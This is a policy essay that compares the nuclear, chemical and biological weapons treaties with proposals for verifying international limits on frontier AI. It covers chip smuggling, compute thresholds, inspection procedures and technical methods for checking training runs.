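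Iraq cheated on the treaty even though inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research center twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly at the same center. They had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. These agreements are voluntary, and 137 countries had one in force in 2024. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 190 countries it checked.

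The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan got around the supplier rules. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company where he worked and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment program. He later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private businesses. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and middlemen in Dubai shipped them. The network had operated for well over a decade when Western agencies exposed it in 2003 by stopping a ship carrying parts to Libya.

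Inspectors detected North Korea's undeclared plutonium work, but governments did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. In 1992 IAEA laboratories analyzed samples from North Korea's main nuclear site and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access and made a deal with the United States that later collapsed. In 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows members to withdraw on three months' notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Sanctions since then have not made it give up its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

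Iran is the current test of nuclear controls. It has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). If all of it is at 60 percent, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one such quantity within a month. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors away from them since. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) told Iran that a check of the uranium was overdue, and inspectors have still not been able to make one. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not proceed under threat of attack. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and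 Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" that month.

The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared just before the bombing. In a January letter, the IAEA (2026) warned that without reports and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Governments can learn from the agency's accounting precisely how much material they have lost track of, but the accounting cannot force Iran to let inspectors in.

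### Chips in the place of uranium

Most proposals to copy the regime for AI replace fissile material with advanced chips. The table sets out how each part might carry over.

| Part of the nuclear regime | Possible AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty bargain | Countries that forgo frontier training get access to frontier models | Poorly so far, since the United States cut off its allies in June 2026 |
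| Declarations | A register of AI chips and data centers | Well for new chips, less well for the millions already sold |
| Material accounting | Counting chips by serial number | Well, but a chip's location does not reveal its use |
| Inspections | Checks on what the chips are computing | Largely untested |
| Supplier rules | Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Well, because there are so few suppliers |
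| Sanctions | Cutting off chips, or action by the Security Council | Poorly against the United States or China, which both have a veto |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than plutonium. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. In standard eight-chip servers, these would weigh around 500 tonnes and draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Inspectors can also count chips individually, which avoids the measurement errors of a plutonium plant. A chip smuggled today will be a poor one in five years, whereas plutonium stolen in 1980 still works in a bomb.

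Inspecting often enough is harder. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in about a month, so monthly checks might just be enough. OpenAI's entire stock of chips at the end of 2025 could in theory finish it in under two days, so inspectors could not rely on visits to companies of that size and would have to monitor the computers continuously.

The compute needed for a given AI ability also keeps shrinking. Physics sets the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, though experts still disagree about it by a factor of eight. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, it falls by that same factor in about two years. An AI inspectorate would have to lower its compute threshold every year, and so watch more and more sites.

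A deeper problem is that civilian use is harder to separate from dangerous use in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear power stations mostly run on uranium that is useless for weapons without further enrichment. Iran's Bushehr reactor, for example, uses fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on the few plants that could enrich the uranium to that level. AI chips have no similar division, because the ones used to answer a billion people's questions can also train the next frontier model. People can also use chips located in another country over the internet, which is impossible with plutonium.

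AI models also differ from bombs in that a thief who steals a model's weights can make unlimited copies. A regime that relies on controlling chips has to act before training finishes, because afterwards it can only limit how many copies people run at once.

Countries also haven't agreed on what an AI treaty would forbid. A country without the right to nuclear weapons breaks the nuclear treaty if it builds one, and nobody disputes what a nuclear bomb is. A threshold of 10^26 training operations is a less meaningful line, because a model trained with slightly less is about as dangerous as one trained with slightly more. But even the nuclear treaty permits activities that can bring a country close to a bomb. It sets no limit on enrichment, which is how Iran could get so close to weapons-grade material. It also lets countries withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel naval submarines,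 provided they don't use it for explosives. A similar exemption for military use in an AI treaty could exclude much of what the treaty was meant to control.

Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. This makes national control easier in one respect, since a company has to obey its own government. But it makes an international agreement harder, because a government would have to open its companies' secrets to foreign inspectors.

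The most important difference is which countries the rules restrain. The nuclear regime mainly stops countries without weapons from getting them. The IAEA inspects only selected facilities in the five recognized nuclear powers, and only by invitation. Frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China, so the countries that most need restraining already have the technology, as the nuclear powers already have weapons. The closer precedent is the series of treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles for decades, but the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

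### What chip smuggling reveals

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly, which gives some evidence of how well governments can control these chips. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed just within the first limits, and the government tightened the limits a year after introducing them. In January 2026 it loosened the rules and began to consider sales of one powerful chip, the H200, case by case.

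In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000. If all 140,000 were as good as an H100, they could supply four training runs of 10^26 operations at once. The low estimate is less than a third of what one run needs. No nuclear inspector would accept an estimate that uncertain, and a range that wide means that nobody is keeping accounts of the chips.

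Prosecutions confirm that chips are being smuggled. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of them labeled with the name of a made-up company. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors brought a much larger case, charging three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert servers to China. They allege that a buyer in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that the conspirators set up thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors. The IAEA's glossary lists a similar method among the ways to hide the theft of nuclear material, which is to replace fuel assemblies with dummies. Court cases give only a minimum for the amount of smuggling, since they leave out smugglers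 who weren't caught.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 there was no evidence of chips being diverted. If Nvidia had no such evidence, the prosecutions since then suggest that a supplier can sell most of the world's AI chips without knowing much about where they end up.

This is stronger evidence against relying on export controls alone than against the comparison with uranium. The United States has copied the supplier rules without the declarations, accounting and inspections that back them up. Khan's network showed that supplier rules on their own can be evaded, and it used some of the same trading routes through Southeast Asia.

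The controls have still had an effect, since Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. A country with ten bombs' worth of uranium can become a nuclear power, whereas a country with 140,000 smuggled chips is still far behind in total computing power. But that many chips is plenty to train one dangerous model, so chip controls are much better at slowing a national industry than at preventing any particular model.

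Governments could add the missing accounting fairly cheaply. A server at a known position can check a chip's rough location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometers away. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that does this, which customers could choose to install. Smugglers would not install it, so it would catch diversion only if governments made it compulsory and treated any chip that didn't reply as missing.

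### Proposals for a nuclear-style AI agency

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international body like the IAEA for the most capable AI. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold. Such a body would be stronger than the IAEA, which can report a violation but cannot stop anyone from building a bomb. People often overestimate the IAEA's powers in this way. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents the agency as a model of "veto power", a formal authority to block dangerous uses of research. The IAEA had no such authority in North Korea or Iran.

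Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose building the restriction into the chips themselves. They describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of compute. Some of its mechanisms resemble nuclear accounting, including a global register, a record of each chip's owners and checks on buyers. Others have no nuclear equivalent. A chip could stop working unless its digital license is renewed, or could connect only to a small fixed group of other chips, which would make it useless in a giant cluster. Nobody can build such limits into uranium, so they would be a real advantage over the nuclear regime if engineers could make them tamper-proof.

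They concede that not all these mechanisms are ready to deploy, and those that depend on new hardware would not cover the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold. They also propose that an expert panel lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before. This is sensible, but each reduction would come after somebody had already found a way to use less compute.

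Barnett and Scher propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI development everywhere, before they agree on whether to use it. They also consider a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They argue that this would be stable only if countries could see a good deal of each other's work. Iran's case gives a reason to doubt that stability, because sabotage can destroy the visibility countries need to decide what to do next. The 2025 strikes badly damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but they also ended the inspections that other governments relied on to know where its uranium was.

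### Is AI harder to control than weapons were?

Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons entirely. An essay from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory says that AI "cannot be stored in a warehouse" and compares it to electricity and arithmetic. It concludes that governments neither can nor should control the fundamentals of AI, though it treats some applications and data sets relevant to national security differently. The argument is right about published methods, but it does not apply to chips, which are physical goods that can be stored in warehouses.

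The National Institute for Public Policy doubts China's good faith, arguing that Beijing accepts the benefits of trade agreements but uses state power to avoid enforcement. If so, an AI agreement would need inspections good enough to work without trust, as the missile treaties did. CNAS (2022) expects any arms control for AI to be difficult but perhaps possible in some cases.

Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026) makes the most systematic case for pessimism. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI less favorable to coordination on most of them. AI is valuable to armies and businesses alike, has no close substitute and brings prestige, unlike chemical weapons, which bring disgrace. Its software is also hard to inspect. The comparison is Dasdan's own judgment, and the dimensions overlap. For example, strategic value, the convergence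 of military and economic motives, and dual use all partly reflect AI's usefulness for nearly everything. Dasdan also grants that large-scale computing is partly observable and that entry barriers at the frontier are high, and chip proposals depend on both features.

Dasdan's underlying argument comes from game theory. In it, two countries can each restrain their AI development or race ahead. The payoff is T for racing alone, R for joint restraint, P for a joint race, and S for restraint while the other races. If T > R > P > S, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both held back. If R is greater than T, perhaps because racing risks a catastrophe even for the winner, a country will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so. Dasdan argues that the first ordering is plausible for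 AI but does not claim to have proved it, and he acknowledges that other researchers favor the second.

Inspections help in both situations. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries that meet again and again can sustain restraint if each threatens to race once it catches the other cheating. Say that cheating stays hidden for *k* months, and that a country values each month's payoff at a fraction *d* of the month before. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as

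d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With invented payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If *d* is 0.9, restraint holds when inspectors detect cheating within about six and a half months. Faster detection can therefore make an agreement work between countries that don't trust each other at all. The result fails if a few months' lead gives the cheater a permanent advantage, because racing in response then comes too late. Pessimists and treaty designers disagree mainly about how long such a lead would last, and nuclear history cannot settle the question. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years and was not decisive.

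Dasdan's last dimension is time. The nonproliferation treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and stronger inspections came only after Iraq had cheated. He conjectures that governments will have less time between clear evidence of dangerous AI and its use. If he is right, it would help governments to start counting chips before they agree on any limits. In North Korea, inspectors had to reconstruct years of past plutonium production from waste and samples, and they never fully established the amount. Future inspectors will face the same problem with any AI chips sold without a record.

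## How chemical and biological treaties treat private firms and laboratories

Chemical weapons inspectors visit private companies that make plastics, pesticides and medicines and hide their recipes from competitors. Nuclear inspectors mostly visit plants that governments own or closely supervise, so chemical inspections are a better test of whether a technology can be controlled when many private actors hold valuable secrets.

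The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply. By July 2023, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

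### Which chemicals and plants the rules cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical counts if someone makes or holds it to poison people. Chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's lists, because the world needs huge amounts of it to treat water and make plastics, but Syria still broke the treaty when its forces dropped chlorine on civilians. The lists only determine who has to report to the OPCW and admit its inspectors, and the ban also covers chemicals that aren't listed. AI laws could work the same way, with a compute threshold to select developers for inspection and general prohibitions that apply to everyone.

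The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals and could switch to making weapons. OPCW (2025) reports the number of sites and inspections for 2024, and dividing sites by inspections gives the average number of years between visits.

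| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams for research or medicine | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
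| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Members had declared 5,502 sites in 80 countries by the end of 2024, and 5,072 of them were large enough for inspection. Each member has a national authority that collects declarations from companies and passes them to the OPCW. Britain's authority contacts about 350 organizations a year, and British law imposes the same duties on companies, universities and individuals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

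The thresholds exempt most university chemistry. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare them to the OPCW. In theory, 100 grams of VX is about 10,000 lethal doses. The negotiators accepted that risk because they mainly wanted to stop armies, which need tonnes. National law has to deal with smaller amounts, and in Britain anyone who makes or holds the most toxic chemicals needs a license. A compute threshold has the same weakness, because it can reveal a national AI program but will miss a small group with one dangerous model.

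The lists also change slowly. The members first added chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2019, a year after Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents decades earlier. If an AI agency took that long to update its threshold, the threshold would apply to models that were no longer in use.

### An inspection, step by step

A routine inspection of an ordinary organic chemicals plant goes as follows.

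1. The OPCW selects the plant partly at random and gives the government 120 hours' notice. For Schedule 2 plants the notice is 48 hours.
2. Inspectors arrive with approved equipment, which officials check before escorting them to the site.
3. The plant's managers brief the inspectors for up to three hours on what the plant makes, its safety rules and which areas contain confidential information.
4. The inspectors tour the plant. They compare the equipment with the declaration and look for any sign that the plant has made a Schedule 1 chemical.
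5. They examine records and sometimes ask for a sample, which the plant's staff usually take while the inspectors watch.
6. Before leaving, they give the government their preliminary findings and a list of any documents or samples they want to take with them.

An inspection of an ordinary plant may last no more than 24 hours, compared with 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant. In 2024, inspections of ordinary plants averaged about eight inspector-days, where an inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

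Under managed access, inspectors can check compliance while the site protects confidential information. The convention's most detailed rules are for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in some other way. For example, a company could cover the control panel that shows its reaction temperatures and still let inspectors see that the pipes lead to a tank of paint solvent.

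Inspectors can also analyze samples in a way that protects trade secrets. They separate a sample's chemicals and compare each one's pattern of fragments with a database. The software has a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so it would not reveal a company's secret catalyst. However, only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included sampling, so inspectors usually rely on what they see and read.

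The convention's confidentiality annex covers the information that leaves the site. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need. The OPCW classifies sensitive material, restricts it to staff who need it and makes employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A special commission handles disputes over leaks. The OPCW still refers to one former owner of chemical weapons, widely reported to be South Korea, only as "a State Party", because that government asked for secrecy.

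These rules bind the OPCW's staff but not foreign spies. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents in The Hague with a car full of equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. An AI inspectorate would attract more such attempts, because frontier model weights are worth far more than most chemical recipes. This is a good reason to design inspections so that the inspectorate holds very little sensitive information.

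### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

American chemical companies helped negotiators design the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections and hosted trial runs. When the Senate debated ratification in 1997, their trade association lobbied for the treaty. It wanted to separate ordinary chemistry from poison gas in the public's mind, and to avoid the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries that don't join. The association warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

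Congress added protections in a 1998 law. Inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant, and a company can sue the US government for its loss if an inspection leaks its trade secrets. This is a practical answer to the constitutional problem of taking trade secrets, since the government can insist on inspection if it is willing to pay for leaks.

AI developers have less reason to welcome such a bargain. Chemical companies made their money from plastics and drugs, so they gave up almost nothing they wanted to sell. A limit on frontier training would restrict the product that AI companies value most. They might still accept it if it bound their competitors too, or if countries that joined could buy chips and AI services that others could not. The comparison therefore holds better for rules that require openness than for rules that slow development.

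### What the inspections miss

Inspectors have routinely visited private industry since 1997. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. But members' declarations are often late or inaccurate. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 21 of the 90 members with activities to declare for 2024 missed the deadline. In 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Mistakes in declarations also led to three more visits, to plants that weren't subject to inspection.

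Trade records are worse. Exporting and importing countries both report their shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and in 2023 their reports disagreed on 567 of the 807 transfers large enough for both to declare, about 70 percent. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical errors, but a real diversion would be easy to hide among them. A register of AI chips could avoid some such errors by tracking serial numbers, as long as buyers and sellers reported resales.

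Syria is the clearest failure. It joined in 2013, declared a stockpile and let international teams destroy more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept part of its program secret and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Its investigators eventually showed that Syrian forces were responsible for some attacks, but couldn't stop the attacks.

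The treaty allows challenge inspections to find hidden sites. The country under suspicion can't refuse one, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can block it. No member has ever asked for one. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources, provoking a challenge in return or finding nothing. The 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, though the treaty contains no such exception. Members of an AI agreement might likewise never use a right to inspect suspicious data centers.

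### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans germ weapons much as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical ones, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants, but many members send none. A support unit of about four people serves nearly 190 countries, whereas the OPCW, which oversees the chemical treaty, has around 500 staff.

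The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

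Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. A 2001 draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and production plants, admit inspectors to a small random selection of them and allow investigations of suspected violations. It included managed access, which lets sites protect confidential information during inspections. The United States rejected the draft on July 25, 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not detect cheating and would endanger national security and confidential business information. The talks collapsed, and the members have not agreed on an inspection system since.

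American drug companies had also opposed routine visits, through PhRMA, the trade association that later challenged Oregon's disclosure law. They had a better argument than chemical companies. A rival can identify a chemical from a sample but still has to work out how to make it, while a sample of a valuable microbe contains everything needed to grow more. Model weights are similar, because anyone who copies them has the finished product. Limits on what inspectors can take away therefore need to be much stricter for biotechnology and AI than for chemicals.

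Military secrecy and doubts about detection probably contributed more to the collapse than business secrets did. Six weeks after the rejection, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had been testing a model of a Soviet germ bomb and had built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see how easily terrorists could build one. Officials called the work defensive, but routine visits might have exposed it. Mahley's complaint about detection was also serious, because a vaccine plant can quickly make a weapon and clean its equipment. A government with the same doubts about AI inspections could cite trade secrets when it mainly wants to protect military projects.

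In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. That system would have to overcome the problem Mahley described, since better analysis doesn't help much if inspectors have no right to collect evidence.

### Dangerous pathogens in university laboratories

Individual governments have gone further than the biological treaty. In 1995 an American with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier, and Congress responded with controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress also required laboratories to register if they held certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Anyone who works with select agents must pass an FBI background check. Universities must follow the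 same rules as companies and government laboratories.

The Federal Select Agent Program has few enough registered organizations to supervise them closely. There were 291 at the end of 2015, according to Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016), and roughly 230 by the early 2020s. The program carried out 197 inspections in 2023, nearly one for every organization, and 8,599 people had current security approval. It denied access to 17 others.

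Laboratories reported 215 possible releases that year, which include accidental exposures of workers. One worker fell ill, and nobody infected anyone outside a laboratory. There were no thefts, and all eight reported losses were record-keeping errors. Frontier AI developers have no comparable duty to report every escape from a sandbox. If they did, reports would probably rise sharply at first, which would be a sign that the system was working.

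The program has also had serious failures:

- In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from bacteria in the laboratory. The university didn't report it for over a year, and the case came out only after an outside campaigner requested its records. Regulators suspended the research, and the university paid $1 million.
- For more than a decade the Army's Dugway Proving Ground sent out anthrax samples that it believed its staff had killed. Some were alive. The shipments had reached nearly 200 laboratories by the time a company noticed in 2015.
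- In 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and many containers labeled with the names of infectious diseases.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who was authorized to work with the bacteria. Registration is therefore much better at controlling careless institutions than at stopping trusted insiders or people who never register. The same would be true of registration for AI, though a frontier data center is much harder to hide than a few laboratory freezers.

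*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would apply this approach to AI models. Federal agencies would publish hazard levels within six months, modeled partly on the biosafety levels for containing germs in laboratories, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The levels suit AI in one respect, because they put the strictest rules on the few most dangerous projects. But a laboratory normally knows which organism it is handling before work begins, while an AI developer discovers many of a model's abilities only after training it. The developer would therefore have to use strict containment until tests showed that weaker measures were enough.

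### Checking a training run without taking the weights

Inspectors might be able to check an AI company's claims using the same approach as the OPCW's blinded instrument. They would ask a specific question and learn little more than whether the answer is yes or no.

Inspectors could use hashes to check how a company trained a model. A hash is a short code that anyone with a file can compute from it. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, and changing even one of the model's weights produces a different hash. During training, the developer would save the weights at regular intervals and give the inspectors a hash of each saved version, along with hashes of the training data. The inspectors would later choose a few intervals at random. A computer that both sides had examined would repeat the training for those intervals on the developer's premises and report only whether the results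 matched. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a system along these lines in 2023.

Random checks make this affordable. Suppose a developer splits a run into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 5 percent of them. The chance of catching at least one false interval in *n* checks is

1 − 0.95^n

which reaches 95 percent after 59 checks. Repeating 59 intervals takes about 0.6 percent of the original computing power, so checking a $139 million run would cost roughly $800,000.

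Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the small errors grow as training continues, so an honest developer's results might not match if the training is repeated on different chips. In 2024 researchers at Stanford found a way to correct for this and reproduced the training of GPT-2 exactly across three types of Nvidia chip. GPT-2 has 117 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a trillion-weight model.

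This method also can't detect a second run that the developer never declared. Inspectors would have to account for the developer's other chips, and random sampling can help with that too. A secret run on 32,000 H100s would have occupied about 1.8 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. If inspectors could find out what any given chip was doing, checking about 160 at random would give them a 95 percent chance of finding one involved in the run. They would still miss a run at a data center they didn't know about.

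A zero-knowledge proof avoids repeating the work. The developer publishes a hash of its weights and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that hash gave a certain answer. An inspector can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. A regulator could use this to confirm that the model a company sells is the one that passed a safety test. In 2024 researchers produced such a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Proving a training step is much harder. Another team that year needed about 15 minutes per step for a model with only 10 million weights, and a real training run has many thousands of steps.

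Secure enclaves are closer to ordinary use. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps data encrypted from the computer's owner and signs a statement of what code it ran. Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used an enclave to run a test without either side having to show the other its files. The trial used an old public model in place of a secret one. But a data center's owner has physical access to the chips. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from enclaves on current server processors, and showed that an attacker could then also fake the statements from Nvidia's chips. Inspectors would need seals, cameras or surprise visits to protect the hardware.

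*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could use these methods to verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, but others would need major investment in new equipment. So far no developer has publicly shown that any of these methods works on a full frontier training run.

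### Accounting for chip time

A simpler approach, proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), is for each company to record every job its chips perform, including the type of work, the user, the model, the data and the number of chip-hours. The company would show auditors the detailed records and publish only totals, including the share of its computing power that goes to making its models more capable. In the paper's example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut that share from 66 percent to 20 percent and use 51 percent to serve customers.

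Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of the method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, OpenAI could have hidden the equivalent of about 104,000 H100s at the end of 2025, enough to do a 10^26-operation training run in four weeks. The method can therefore show whether a company has slowed down overall, but it can't prove that the company hasn't trained a particular model.

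*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, proposes tamper-evident records of chip use, so that companies can't quietly rewrite them. One way to make such records is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. This reveals later changes, but not entries that were false from the start. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep the records, and a secretariat run jointly by the participating countries would receive only certain narrowly defined data. The chemical treaty divides work between national authorities and the OPCW in a similar way.

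Daley also identifies a limit that better technology can't remove. If a large lead in AI gives a country a lasting and decisive advantage, that country has no reason to join a system that warns its rivals. He cites the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed, and that year's treaty banned only tests that countries could detect from a distance, leaving underground tests legal. Governments could do the same with AI by agreeing first on limits they can check from outside, such as the number of chips in a country's largest data centers.

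Another obstacle is that military and intelligence agencies may refuse any monitoring of their data centers. Partly for this reason, *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty to stop dangerous AI development, would let inspectors use different methods at different data centers. This flexibility makes the treaty easier to sign but gives each country an obvious place to hide a training run. The chemical treaty covers military sites as well as private ones, with managed access to protect their secrets.

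### Martin and Kelly's model

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly make the most direct recent case that governments can apply such limits to frontier AI. Their *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in Just Security on November 17, 2026, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published the next day, argues that governments can constrain both the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited".

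Reporting and auditing have a strong precedent in the OPCW, which has collected reports from private companies and inspected them for nearly three decades without ruining their business. Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. The OPCW used 2,223 inspector-days on industry in 2024, about 16 times the effort of METR's study of Anthropic, which took two and a half people eleven weeks. An inspectorate of that size could give each of a dozen frontier developers a study as long as METR's every year. Finding qualified people would be harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, and for standard levels of assurance that state what an audit can and can't establish.

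Verification is the weakest of their three elements. Chemical inspectors look for molecules with a known pattern, but a dangerous ability in an AI model has none. Limits on training compute or chip use are easier to verify than limits on what a model can do, so an AI agreement based on these treaties would be most credible if it started with compute and chips. It would also have to cover internal use of AI models, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

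Their argument about incentives is more open to dispute, because it depends on both the payoffs and how quickly each country could detect cheating. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, similarly argues that a slowdown by one country alone would not work and that any agreement needs ways to check both countries. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical methods together. Chemical companies prepared in a similar way by hosting trial inspections years before the treaty took effect.
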